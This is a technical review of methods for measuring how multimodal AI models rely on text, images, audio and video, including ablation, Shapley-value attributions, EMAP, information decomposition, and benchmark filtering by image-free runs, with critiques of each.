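In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) tested every combination of video, audio and text. They chose 27 objects and events, such as a barking dog or someone playing a guitar, that people could recognize from any one of the three modalities about 93–95% of the time. Each question asks for a fact about one of these objects or events without naming it. The options are the right answer, the answers for three others, and a refusal to answer.

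The researchers didn't delete anything. They swapped one, two or all three modalities for those of other objects, and they used both real and AI-generated recordings. With generated recordings and no instruction to reason step by step, the average accuracy of ten models was:

| Swapped | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0% |
| Audio | 89.3% |
| Video | 83.9% |
| Text | 70.5% |
| Video and audio | 79.6% |
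| Text and audio | 68.7% |
| Text and video | 36.4% |
| All three | 52.6% |

Swapping the text lowered scores by 19.5 points even though the video and audio both still indicated the right object. This is good evidence that the models often follow the text over the other two inputs. The 0.7-point drop from swapping the audio is harder to interpret, since the video and text still supply the answer. Al Nazi and colleagues point out that the text descriptions may be richer than the recordings, so the preference for text may partly reflect that difference.

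The researchers also calculated Shapley values, which average about 27 points for text, 15 for video and −4 for audio across the ten models. Audio has a negative value in seven of them, so they conclude that it actively harms performance in most models.

This conclusion depends on an unusual baseline. When all three modalities are swapped, refusing to answer almost always counts as correct, so the 52.6% in the last row mostly measures willingness to refuse. A baseline should instead measure how often a model gets the original answer without any of the right inputs. Restoring only the right audio lowers accuracy from 52.6% to 36.4%, and this drop is the only negative term in audio's average Shapley value. In every other combination, adding the right audio raised average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.3 points.

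The individual models follow the same pattern. The three with positive audio values, VideoLLaMA2, Phi-4 and Uni-MoE-2, are the three that scored lowest when everything was swapped. Gemini 2.0, which refused most often in that condition, has the most negative value, −24. If the baseline were 20%, the expected score from guessing among the five options, audio's average value would be about +7. Audio still contributes least, but the evidence that it lowers scores is weak.

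In the conditions with two swapped modalities, the model usually receives three different objects because the researchers chose each replacement independently, and nothing indicates which object is the original. In more than 96% of these cases, the answer key still gives the original object's answer and counts a refusal as wrong.

The answer options probably provide the missing clue, because they often include the original object's answer but not those of the replacements. When the researchers removed the options and retested two Qwen models, accuracy with two swapped modalities was only about 6%, compared with about 66% on intact inputs. We would expect such a drop if the options reveal which object the question is about, though the researchers take it as a sign that options make the test easier. With two modalities swapped, models did best when the text was intact if they had options, but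 worst if they didn't.

### Dividing the credit among words and image patches

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, object to using accuracy to measure reliance at all. If a model answers a question wrongly because it misreads the image, deleting the image can't lower its accuracy on that question, so the measured reliance is zero even though the answer depended on the image.

Their other objection concerns models that judge whether a caption fits an image. Suppose the caption describes a cat, the image shows a dog, and the model correctly answers that they don't match. If the tester deletes the image or swaps in an unrelated one, the model will probably still answer "no match", which counts as correct. Accuracy again shows no reliance on the image, although the model may have compared the original image and caption carefully.

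MM-SHAP therefore measures changes in the model's output, such as the probability it gives to its answer, whether or not that answer is right. It treats every word token and every patch of the image as a team member and calculates a Shapley value φ for each. It then adds up their sizes, ignoring the signs:

*T* = sum of |φ| over the text tokens

*I* = sum of |φ| over the image patches

text share = *T* / (*T* + *I*)

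Suppose two words have values of +0.30 and −0.10 and two patches have +0.15 and +0.05. Then *T* is 0.40, *I* is 0.20, and the text share is 67%. If the signs were kept, text and image would each total 0.20. MM-SHAP ignores signs because the model is still using the text when a word lowers the probability of an answer.

An exact calculation would require running the model on every subset of tokens, which for 40 tokens means about a trillion runs. For *p* tokens, Parcalabescu and Frank sample 2*p* + 1 subsets, or 81 in this case. They report that the number of subsets makes little difference to averages over a whole dataset. But because MM-SHAP ignores signs, random errors in the Shapley values can't cancel within a modality. An input that the model ignores completely would still get a small share, so shares of a few per cent don't prove reliance.

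The result also depends on how the tester hides tokens. Parcalabescu and Frank replace words with the mask token and black out image patches by setting their pixels to zero. Models trained to predict hidden words have seen the mask token in training, but they may not have seen black squares. If the squares change the output, part of the image's share is a response to the masking. The researchers also choose the number of patches, which they adjust to roughly match the length of the text, usually giving 16.

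For LXMERT on questions about photographs, three methods give three different impressions:

| Method | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after deleting this modality | 31% | 8% |
| Perceptual score | 32.5 | 41.6 |
| MM-SHAP share | 48.5% | 51.5% |

Deleting the question lowers performance the most, but Parcalabescu and Frank reasonably respond that this reflects the task more than the model, since the question also specifies what to answer. The perceptual score partly shares this problem, because the mismatched question it substitutes usually asks for a different kind of answer.

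MM-SHAP's text share also varies a lot with the data. When LXMERT judged whether captions matched photographs, the share was 35.5% for matching captions and 62.8% for random ones. On VALSE, a benchmark in which one phrase of a caption may be wrong, LXMERT's text share averaged 41.9%. CLIP, which encodes the image and caption separately and compares them at the end, averaged 50.7%, and four versions of ALBEF averaged between 56% and 62%.

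Frank and colleagues found that models like LXMERT depend more on images, while Gat and colleagues found that text matters more. Parcalabescu and Frank side with Frank and colleagues, citing the 41.9% text share. But Gat and colleagues tested question answering, where LXMERT's text share is 51.5%, so at least part of the disagreement comes from the difference in tasks.

### Extending MM-SHAP to models that write text

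LXMERT picks an answer from a fixed list, but a chat model generates its answer one token at a time. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended MM-SHAP to such models. Each input token now has a separate Shapley value for every output token. They divide these values by the sum of their sizes over all input tokens, so that every output token counts equally, and then average over the output:

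*r* = φ of this input token for one output token / sum of |φ| over all input tokens

value of this input token = average of *r* over all output tokens

The text share then follows as before. This version averages before it removes the signs, so an image patch that makes one output word more likely and another less likely can get a value close to zero. In a long answer, this could hide a real influence.

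The four models tested, each with 7 billion parameters, relied heavily on text when answering questions about photographs. The text share was 85% for mPLUG-Owl3, 87% for BakLLaVA, 89% for LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna and 97% for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral. When the models explained their answers, the text share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points, and it fell further when they reasoned before answering than when they explained an answer they had already given. Most of these results come from samples of 100 questions per dataset.

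When the text share is 97%, the image may still be responsible for more than 3% of the model's accuracy. The text contains the question and the instructions, and hiding parts of them can change which task the model performs. A single image patch can also determine the answer while dozens of words affect its phrasing. Comparing text shares between models on the same questions, or between answers and explanations, is safer than drawing conclusions from a single percentage.

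### Cooperation scores and same-class swaps

In their SHAPE scores, Hu and colleagues use Shapley values to divide a model's accuracy among whole modalities. One score is a modality's Shapley value as a fraction of the model's full accuracy. The other, called cooperation, is the interaction defined above, which they also report as a percentage of full accuracy.

When one modality is missing, Hu and colleagues replace it with zeros. When both are missing, they use the accuracy of always giving the most common answer instead of running the model. They argue that an all-zero input always produces the same prediction, and that this prediction depends on accidents of training.

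This baseline accounts for most of the models' score on CMU-MOSEI, a dataset of video clips where the task is to judge the speaker's sentiment from the sound and the transcript. Always answering "positive" scores 71%, and the models scored about 80%. The text contributed about 11% of the models' score, and the sound and the cooperation contributed close to nothing.

SNLI shows the opposite. The task is to judge whether a premise sentence implies a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. Hu and colleagues treat the two sentences as two modalities. A model that combines them at every layer scores 84.9%, with contributions of 25% from the premise and 35% from the hypothesis, and a cooperation score of 51%. A model that combines them only at the last step scores 69.8%, with a cooperation score of 11%.

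The 51% depends heavily on using zeros to remove a sentence. The better model's accuracy with the premise zeroed, calculated from the published scores, was about 42%. A model trained on hypotheses alone got 66.3%, so the hypothesis supports much higher accuracy than the better model reached with zeros. The interaction is 43 points when calculated from the zeroed accuracies, but only 18 when calculated from the accuracies of models trained on a single sentence. The 18-point figure is a better estimate of how much the task requires both sentences, because the 43-point figure reflects how this particular model responds to zeros.

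Hu and colleagues also refine the perceptual score by separating swaps between examples with the same correct answer from swaps between examples with different correct answers. With the tweets described earlier, only swapping in text with a different sentiment lowered accuracy much, because the text alone is enough to determine the answer.

On SNLI, swapping the premise removed 48% of the better model's accuracy, whether or not the replacement came from a pair with the same answer. The answer depends on how the premise relates to the hypothesis. If same-answer and different-answer swaps reduce accuracy equally, the information is in the combination of inputs. Exclusive-or shows the same pattern, with both kinds of swap reducing accuracy to 50%.

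The hypothesis is a mixed case. A same-answer swap reduced performance by 48% and a different-answer swap by 68%. The 20-point difference suggests that hypotheses also contain their own clues to the answer, which fits the finding that a model can score 66.3% from the hypothesis alone.

### Removing the interaction from a model's predictions

EMAP, short for empirical multimodally-additive projection, is the method that Hessel and Lee developed to test whether a model benefits from combining modalities. It replaces the model's predictions with the closest ones that are a sum of one part that depends only on the text and another that depends only on the image. The procedure for *N* test examples is:

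1. Run the model on every text with every image, which takes *N*² runs, and record its score for each possible answer.
2. For each text, average the scores over all the images.
3. For each image, average the scores over all the texts.
4. For each original pair, add the text's average and the image's average, then subtract the average over all *N*² runs.

The answer with the highest new score is the additive prediction. (One formula in the paper adds the overall average in the last step, but the algorithm correctly subtracts it.) If the additive predictions are less accurate than the model's original ones, the model was getting some answers right by combining the modalities.

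For exclusive-or, suppose a model gives "yes" a score of 1 when the two digits differ and 0 when they match. The average score is 0.5 for each digit of A, for each digit of B, and overall. The additive score is then 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 for every pair, so the prediction becomes a guess. The model that follows A whenever it is present keeps all its accuracy, because its score never depended on B.

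On two datasets of questions about photographs, EMAP lowered LXMERT's accuracy considerably:

| Dataset | LXMERT | After EMAP | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA2 | 70.3% | 40.5% | 23.4% |
| GQA | 60.3% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers conclude that LXMERT combines the image with the question. They also note that text-only models score about as well as the additive version, 44.3% on VQA2 and 41.1% on GQA.

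Hessel and Lee got a very different result on seven tasks based on social media, such as recognizing the intent of an Instagram post or predicting which of two Reddit posts became more popular. In several cases, models that could combine text and image did better than simple additive ones. But on six of the seven tasks, the best model lost almost nothing under EMAP. Its predictions agreed with the additive version in more than 95% of cases, about as often as two copies of a model trained with different random seeds agree. The improvement must have come from better use of each modality separately rather than from combining them.

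A model may lose no performance under EMAP even when the task involves interactions between modalities. Suppose each modality supplies one binary digit, and the answer is "yes" only if both digits are 1. An additive model can solve this by giving each 1 half a point and requiring a full point for "yes". Hessel and Lee counted 16 possible yes/no functions of two binary digits, and an additive model can reproduce all but exclusive-or and its opposite. But with three digits in each modality, none of the more than 5 million random functions they sampled was additive.

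EMAP also takes a lot of computation, since 500 examples require 250,000 runs. For LXMERT, Hessel and Lee therefore averaged its results over 15 random samples of 500 questions. The method needs a score for every answer in a fixed list, so it doesn't work directly on multiple-choice questions with different options. Averaging the scores for "B" over many such questions would mix unrelated answers.

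### Partial information decomposition

Partial information decomposition measures information about the answer in bits and divides the total from two modalities into four parts: redundant information, information unique to A, information unique to B, and synergistic information. The parts are related to three totals that we can estimate from data:

information from A = redundant + unique to A

information from B = redundant + unique to B

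information from A and B together = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

There are four unknowns but only three equations. Subtracting the first two totals from the third gives only a difference:

synergistic − redundant = together − from A − from B

In the extreme cases, the three totals are enough to determine the parts, because no part can be negative. If A and B each contain the answer to a balanced yes/no question, all three totals are 1 bit, and the only solution is 1 bit of redundancy. For exclusive-or, each digit alone provides 0 bits and both together provide 1, so all the information is synergistic.

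Most cases are less clear. Suppose A provides 0.6 bits, B provides 0.5, and together they provide 0.8. Both of these solutions fit:

| Solution | Redundant | Unique to A | Unique to B | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least redundancy | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Most redundancy | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Synergy is zero in one solution and a quarter of the total in the other. More data can't show which solution is correct, because both give the same totals. To choose between them, the method needs a further assumption about what counts as redundant.

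A common definition assumes that redundant and unique information depend only on how each modality by itself relates to the answer. The calculation considers every way of pairing A with B that preserves those two relations, and finds the one in which A and B together provide the least information about the answer. Any information the real pairing provides beyond that minimum counts as synergy. This definition is reasonable, but others give different numbers, so results are comparable only if they use the same one.

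The measurement also depends on whether the "answer" is the correct one or the model's own. Using the correct answers measures how information is distributed in the data, which can contain a lot of synergy that the model never uses. The model's own answers give a measure closer to reliance, because they show what the model responds to.

To apply the decomposition to a large vision-language model, a tester needs its predictions from the image and text together, from the image alone and from the text alone. The model normally produces only the first. The tester can get the other two by replacing one modality with a blank, noise or an average, but this is also ablation. The tester can instead train a small classifier on each encoder's output, but this measures the information available in that output, much of which the language model may not use.

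### Which methods inherit the problem of unfamiliar inputs

All of these methods run the model on inputs that it may never have received in training, unless the tester trains separate models:

| Method | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|
| Ablating every combination, with Shapley values | Every run except the full one, and the runs with the most missing are usually the least familiar |
| MM-SHAP | Nearly every run, since most have some words and patches masked |
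| SHAPE | The runs with one modality set to zero, but not the baseline |
| Same-answer and different-answer swaps | Pairs that never occurred together |
| EMAP | All but *N* of the *N*² pairs |
| Partial information decomposition | The single-modality predictions, if they come from ablation |

The properties that make Shapley values attractive don't help with this. They guarantee a fair division of the model's outputs, even when those outputs were mostly a reaction to black squares.

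Unfamiliar inputs can make modalities look either synergistic or redundant. In the example with accuracies of 25%, 70%, 65% and 80%, if an unfamiliar replacement lowers both single-modality accuracies by another 10 points, the interaction rises from −30 to −10, and the modalities seem to overlap much less than they do. Malformer shows the opposite effect. Removing one modality hurt performance only a little, but with two missing, the combined classifier began to flag harmless files. This made the image and the graph look far more redundant than the remaining evidence suggests.

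As with ordinary permutation, a small loss is easier to trust than a large one. EMAP's result on the six social media tasks is convincing because accuracy fell little even though nearly all the averaged pairs were mismatched. LXMERT's 30-point loss on VQA2 is harder to interpret because the averages for each question include its scores with hundreds of irrelevant photographs.

A tester who can train models can avoid most of the problem by training one for each combination of modalities and calculating the Shapley values and the interaction from their accuracies. This takes three models for two modalities and 15 for four, plus the score of the most common answer as a baseline. As with any retraining, the result doesn't show what an existing model relies on. For an existing model, a useful check on the interaction is to measure the four accuracies with two different replacements. If the interaction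 is −30 with deletion and +5 with grey images, the choice of replacement affects the result too much for either number to measure redundancy or synergy.

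## Filtering benchmark questions by ablation

Benchmark designers also use ablation to choose questions. They run one or more models without the images, delete the questions that the models get right, and treat the rest as a test of vision. But a model can answer correctly without the image because of a clue in the text, a memorised test item or luck, and a single run doesn't show which.

### MMStar and MMMU-Pro

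*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced MMStar, a benchmark built this way. The researchers gave eight language models 22,401 questions from six existing benchmarks, without the images, and kept each question that no more than two models answered correctly. This left 11,607 questions, from which three experts chose 1,500.

If eight models guess independently on a four-option question, the probability that at least three are right is 32%. Chance alone could therefore have led the filter to discard almost a third of the questions that needed their images. The filter removed 48% of the pool in total.

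The researchers then tested 22 language models on the final set without images. Most scored near or below the 24.6% expected from guessing, which the researchers take as proof that the images are necessary. But the filtering almost guaranteed low scores for the eight models used to do it. It kept only questions that at most two of the eight had answered correctly, so their average couldn't exceed 25% unless their answers changed. They averaged 19.4%. The other 14 models averaged 20.2%, which is also below chance, so refusals and badly formatted answers probably lowered the scores too.

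Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, used a stricter test of whether a question is answerable without its image. They ran four language models ten times on each of MMMU's college-level questions, without the image, and required an answer even if a model responded that it needed the image. A question counted as answerable for a model if the model was right more than five times, and they removed questions that at least three of the four models could answer. One example asks for the labels of five stages of a viral infection in a figure. Llama-3-70B responded that it couldn't see the figure, but it correctly picked the option that listed the stages in the usual order.

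This rule removes very few questions because of lucky guesses. If a model makes ten independent random guesses on a four-option question, it has a 2% chance of being right more than five times, and the chance that three of four models do so is about 3 in 100,000. Even if each model repeated a single random guess ten times, the rule would remove only 5% of questions.

Yue and colleagues also raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, which lowered the expected score for guessing from 24.9% to 12.8%. The final set has 1,730 questions. *MIRAGE* describes them as having four options, so it apparently used the version without the added options. In its test, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (48%) correctly without images, even though the filter had removed the questions that language models could answer in 2024.

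### How B-Clean works

*MIRAGE* proposes a filter called B-Clean, which cleans an existing benchmark for one particular comparison of models:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark in mirage-mode.
2. Remove every question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed questions, and also remove the questions that this model answers correctly.
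4. Run the models on the remaining questions with the images.

The researchers applied it to GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, leaving out the third step. The last column of this table shows how many questions would remain if every question required its image and the three models guessed independently:

| Benchmark | Questions | Kept by B-Clean | Kept after random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
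| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 | 494 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 514 | 1,024 |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 733 |

The last column is calculated from the chance that all three guesses are wrong. With five options, each guess is wrong 80% of the time, so all three are wrong 0.8³ = 51% of the time. The filter would remove the other 49% of a five-option benchmark even if no question had any clue in its text. It would remove 87.5% of a yes/no benchmark, and 89% of a five-option benchmark if ten models guessed instead of three.

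The number of options therefore matters, and the benchmarks' own papers are the place to check it. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MedXpertQA*, confirm that the multimodal questions have five. Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025), in *MicroVQA*, give a random baseline of 22.0%, so some of their questions must have fewer than five. Random guessing would then remove 53% of MicroVQA. (Using 22% instead of 20% also lowers the chance-corrected ratios given earlier for MicroVQA by 2 to 3 points.)

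Real models don't guess independently. On five-option questions, the filter would remove only 20% of an image-dependent set if all three models always picked the same option, and 60% if no two were ever right about the same question.

B-Clean removed 74–77% of each benchmark, more than random guessing explains, so the models must have got some information from the text. But lucky guesses probably removed many questions too. If, as before, a model either knows an answer or guesses, and the three models guess independently, filtering MicroVQA leaves 47% of the questions that no model can answer from the text. The 240 questions left would then come from about 506, and lucky guesses would have removed the other 266. If the three models always made the same guess, lucky guesses would have removed only 68.

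The published counts also allow a rough check of how much the models' successes overlapped. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 answered 456 questions correctly without images, Gemini-2.5-Pro 468 and Gemini-3-Pro 335. If the models' successes were independent, 219 questions would remain after filtering, close to the actual 240. The same calculation gives totals well below the actual ones for MedXpertQA-MM (354, compared with 514) and MMMU-Pro (251, compared with 428).

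On the second and third benchmarks, the models tended to succeed on the same questions, as they would if some questions contained clear clues. MicroVQA shows little sign of a separate group of answerable questions for the filter to remove. Perhaps the text of most of its questions rules out an option or two, and the models guess among the rest.

### Why GPT-5.1 fell below chance

After filtering, the models' accuracy with images changed as follows:

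| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, answering 37 of 240 questions correctly. This is below both the 20% expected from guessing among five options and the benchmark's own random-guessing baseline of 22.0%. Random guessing would score this low about 5% of the time if the baseline is 20%, but only about 1% of the time if it is 22%. On the 802 questions that the filter removed, GPT-5.1 scored about 75% with images.

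A model can score below chance on a filtered set because the filter keeps only questions on which the model's default answer is wrong. Suppose again that a question asks which bone is broken in an X-ray, and the answer is "wrist" for 70 patients out of 100. Without the X-rays, a model answers "wrist" every time, and the filter removes those 70 cases. If the model, given the X-rays, correctly reads the 15% that are clear and answers "wrist" for the rest, it scores 74.5% on the full set and 15% on the filtered one.

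When the X-ray is unclear, answering "wrist" is the best policy on the original questions but is always wrong on the remaining 30, so the filtered score understates how well the model would do with ordinary patients. Chance is also no longer a useful baseline, because a model that ignored the images would score 0% if it repeated its earlier answers and about 20% if it picked at random.

Filtering also tends to keep questions whose answer key is wrong, since a sensible model rarely gives the key's incorrect answer. If 3% of MicroVQA's answers were wrong and all of those questions remained, they would make up 13% of the 240. Ambiguous questions tend to remain for the same reason. MicroVQA's experts reviewed their questions individually, so errors may be rare, but biologists tested on the benchmark scored only 50.3%, and some of the questions may be very hard to answer from the image.

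*MIRAGE* describes the remaining questions as ones that none of the models "could answer correctly without visual input". The experiment shows only that none of them did so in one run. The temperature was 1, so answers vary between runs, and a second image-free run would probably produce some right answers. The researchers should have reported a second run, because accuracy on the filtered set is 0% by construction in the first.

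### Comparing models on a filtered set

The researchers warn that B-Clean may miss questions that models can answer from the text. They also say its scores are relative to the models used in the filtering, and should not be treated as absolute or compared with the scores of models left out. This warning is justified, because a fourth model that ignored the images and picked at random should score about 22% on the filtered MicroVQA, ahead of GPT-5.1.

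Even among the three models, the comparison isn't entirely fair. A model that refuses to answer when the image is missing gets fewer questions right in the filtering run, so questions it could have guessed from the text stay in the benchmark. On all three benchmarks, Gemini-3-Pro answered the fewest questions correctly without images and had the highest score after filtering. It also led on the full benchmarks, so this effect may not have changed its rank.

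The other two models switched order on two benchmarks, which the researchers take as a sign that text-based answers had inflated the original rankings. But the new gaps are only 2.0 points on MedXpertQA-MM and 1.1 on MMMU-Pro, too small to establish a new order on about 500 questions. It is more interesting that GPT-5.1 lost its 8-point lead on MMMU-Pro. Oddly, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored about 68% on both the kept and the removed questions there, although it had answered 858 of the removed ones correctly without images. A model that can answer a question without the image is normally more likely to get it right with the image, so the raw answers from that run would be worth checking.

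### The super-guesser

One experiment in *MIRAGE* used ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 of the public training questions with the images removed. On the held-out test set, this "super-guesser" outscored all the multimodal models in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Its written explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

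Memorised test items are an unlikely cause, because Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA and the researchers used a private test set as well as the public one. The model must have learned patterns in the questions, options and answers that the training and test sets share.

The result shows that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't require an X-ray, which is a serious fault in a test of X-ray reading. It doesn't show how the other models got their scores. They may not have trained on ReXVQA's questions or known the patterns, and we would have to ablate their X-rays to find out whether they used them. The comparison with radiologists is also weak evidence of medical skill, because none of the radiologists had studied 100,000 of the benchmark's answers. In practice, the result matters to anyone who trains a multimodal model on ReXVQA's public questions, because the model could reach a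 very high score by learning the same patterns.

### Memorised test items

Memorisation is a different problem, because it can lead a filter to delete good questions. If a model memorised a benchmark question and its answer from a website during training, it can answer without the image. The filter then deletes the question, although anyone who hadn't memorised the answer would need the image.

The MMStar paper tries to measure how much test data leaked into a model's multimodal training. Its leakage score is the model's accuracy without images minus the accuracy of the language model it was built from, with negative results set to zero. The paper argues that a positive score suggests leakage. Sphinx-X-MoE, for example, scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, while its language model, Mixtral-8x7B, scored 25.7%. With images, Sphinx-X-MoE scored only 44.8%.

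Mixtral's refusals and formatting errors explain much of that 17.9-point gain. When the researchers reduced them by putting two solved examples in the prompt, Mixtral's own score rose to 35.1%, and the gain shrank to 8.5 points. The average gain over six benchmarks shrank from 14.2 points to 5.0. The remaining gain need not come from leakage either, since multimodal training often includes exam questions similar to the test items.

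A more direct test is to keep the question and supply a new image that changes the right answer. A model that relies on a memorised answer will give the old one. Zuo and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by having language models reword the questions and add new wrong options before medical experts reviewed them. *MIRAGE* recommends private or regularly updated benchmarks because public ones end up in training data.

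### Training on the test set

An image-free run shows which questions a model can already answer without the image, but not which ones it could learn to answer, as the super-guesser did. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers measure what a model can learn to answer without images before they release a benchmark.

The method is cross-validation. The benchmark designer splits the test questions into five parts, trains a text-only model on four of them with the answers, and scores it on the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every question a score from a model that never trained on it. The average score estimates how much of the benchmark can be solved from patterns in the text, and the individual scores show which questions contain those patterns.

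Brown and colleagues did this with Qwen2-7B. They scored multiple-choice questions by the probability the model gave to the right option, and numerical questions by how close its answer was:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position and depth in pictures) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 |
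| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |

The two large gains are on benchmarks that generate their questions from templates, and the patterns in their answers are easy to find. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them.

Models can learn such patterns without training on the test questions. The researchers trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a multimodal model, on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and 18.8 points without them, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the videos.

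On MMMU, training added nothing by this measure, which uses probabilities, but it added 5.4 points when measured by correct answers. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without images. Brown and colleagues attribute this to knowledge from earlier training. Memorised test questions would produce the same result, because training on some of them doesn't reveal the answers to others.

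They then used hand-written rules based on the patterns to remove questions from VSI-Bench, and compared the result with deleting the same number at random. Removing 54% of the questions by rule increased the gap between LLaVA-Video's scores with and without video, after its extra training, from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Random deletion left it at 12.4. On MMMU, removing 100 questions changed another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range that random deletion produced.

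Brown and colleagues acknowledge that deleting questions can create new patterns. If a designer removes most of the counting questions whose answer is "2", a model can learn to avoid "2". They did not repeat the cross-validation on their filtered benchmark, so nobody knows whether this happened.

### A better filter

A filter should remove a question only if a model repeatedly answers it correctly without the image. Suppose three models each answer a five-option question ten times without the image, and the designer removes the question only if at least one model is right six or more times. If the models guess at random each time, this rule removes about 2% of a set whose questions all require their images, compared with 49% if each model answers once and a single correct answer is enough for removal. For yes/no questions, the threshold has to be higher.

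This works only if the designer shuffles the options before each run. Otherwise, a model biased toward option C will pick it all ten times, and ten runs will provide no more information than one. Shuffling doesn't remove a bias toward an option's content, however. A model biased toward answering "wrist" will choose it in all ten runs, wherever the option appears, and the filter will again keep only the questions about other fractures.

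More runs don't fix this, because a consistent right answer to a single question could come from a real clue or from an expectation that happened to be correct. Where possible, repairing a question is better than deleting it. The designer can add a second image for which the same question has a different answer, as Goyal and colleagues did, or rewrite the options. Burgess and colleagues found that rewriting had a large effect. On the first version of their questions, generated with a simple prompt, GPT-4o scored 93% without images, mostly because the wrong options were easy to rule out.

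The models used to filter a benchmark's questions should not be among those it then compares. Burgess and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude-3.5-Sonnet to find and rewrite easy questions. GPT-4o then lost 41% of its earlier accuracy, while o1 and Gemini-Pro-1.5, which were not used for the rewriting, lost about 35%. Claude-3.5-Sonnet lost 37%, slightly less than Pixtral-Large, which was also not used, so the bias against the filtering models is clearer for GPT-4o.

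Checking which kinds of question were removed also helps. The rules for VSI-Bench removed 85.7% of its medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. In *KMMMU*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of Korean exam questions before and after filtering and found that the range of topics had changed little. Their filter removed questions that models answered correctly with the images, so it selects for difficulty and doesn't test whether the images are needed. Comparing wording can reveal missing topics, but it can't show whether filtering left too many questions with unexpected answers.

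As a last check, the designer runs a model that was not used in the filtering on the remaining questions, without their images, and allows it to guess. If it scores well above chance, the text still contains clues to the answers. If it scores well below chance and refusals do not explain the low score, the filter has kept mainly questions with unexpected answers, and the designer should restore some of the deleted questions.

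## Reading the result and checking it by a second method

A tester who has a score, its margin of error and a count of changed answers still has to explain them. An ablation can have four results, each with several possible explanations that the tester can't distinguish using the ablation alone.

| Result | Possible explanation | What a further test would show if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Large drop | The model used information that is now gone | A model retrained without the input also scores lower than the original |
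| Large drop | The replacement is unfamiliar or suggests a wrong answer | Another replacement gives a much smaller drop |
| Large drop | The model refuses or changes the form of its answers | Permission to guess, or a fairer scoring rule, restores accuracy |
| Large drop | Part of the task disappeared with the input | Restating the task in another modality restores accuracy |
| No drop | The model ignores the input | Its answers stay the same when the input is swapped or edited |
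| No drop | Another input carries the same information | Removing both inputs lowers accuracy |
| No drop | The model uses the input but could have guessed the answer | Its answer changes correctly when an edit changes the right answer |
| No drop | The test is too small | The interval includes a drop large enough to matter |
| Gain | The input distracts the model | An irrelevant input of the same kind also lowers accuracy |
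| Gain | The model changes the form of its answers | The gain disappears when only the content counts |
| Gain | The mix of right answers favours the ablated model | The gain disappears when each right answer has equal weight |
| Changed answers, equal accuracy | The answers vary anyway | A rerun on identical inputs changes just as many |
| Changed answers, equal accuracy | The input helps on some questions and hurts on others | Different types of question show opposite effects |
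| Changed answers, equal accuracy | The model replaces one wrong answer with another | Most of the changed answers are wrong in both runs |

More than one explanation can be true at once. The easiest checks are to read the outputs and to score them again under a different rule, since neither requires new runs.

### A large drop when the task disappears too

Sound and video, like text, can contain part of the task, so removing them can also cause a large drop. *OmniAssistBench* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested models as video assistants, using 300 videos and 685 questions. Most of the user's questions are spoken in the soundtrack. GPT-5 graded the answers, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 100.

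They then removed either the sound or all the video frames for four models. Scores fell most clearly without the frames. The researchers take this as confirmation that the models had lost information they needed to answer. But the benchmark shows the user's goals as subtitles on the screen, and some users give instructions by hand gesture, so removing the frames seems to remove some of the instructions as well as the evidence.

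When the researchers removed the sound, they supplied the spoken questions as text so that the model still had them. Supplying the subtitles as text when the images are removed would show how much of that drop in performance came from losing sight of the scene.

### Success without an input

A model that answers correctly without an input may still use that input when it is present. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions about the colour of bananas correctly with the photographs and 94 without them. A model that has learned that bananas are usually yellow can get 94 right without the photographs, but it may still answer "green" when shown a green one.

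This mistake could be called the partial-input fallacy, after partial-input baselines, which are models that receive only part of the input, such as the hypothesis-only model that scored 66.3% on SNLI. In *Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models learn to ignore the premise when their training data has clues to the answer in the hypothesis. They edited the premises of 600 examples and found that RoBERTa, a text model similar to BERT, could still take the new premise into account, even though the clues would have let it learn to ignore the premise.

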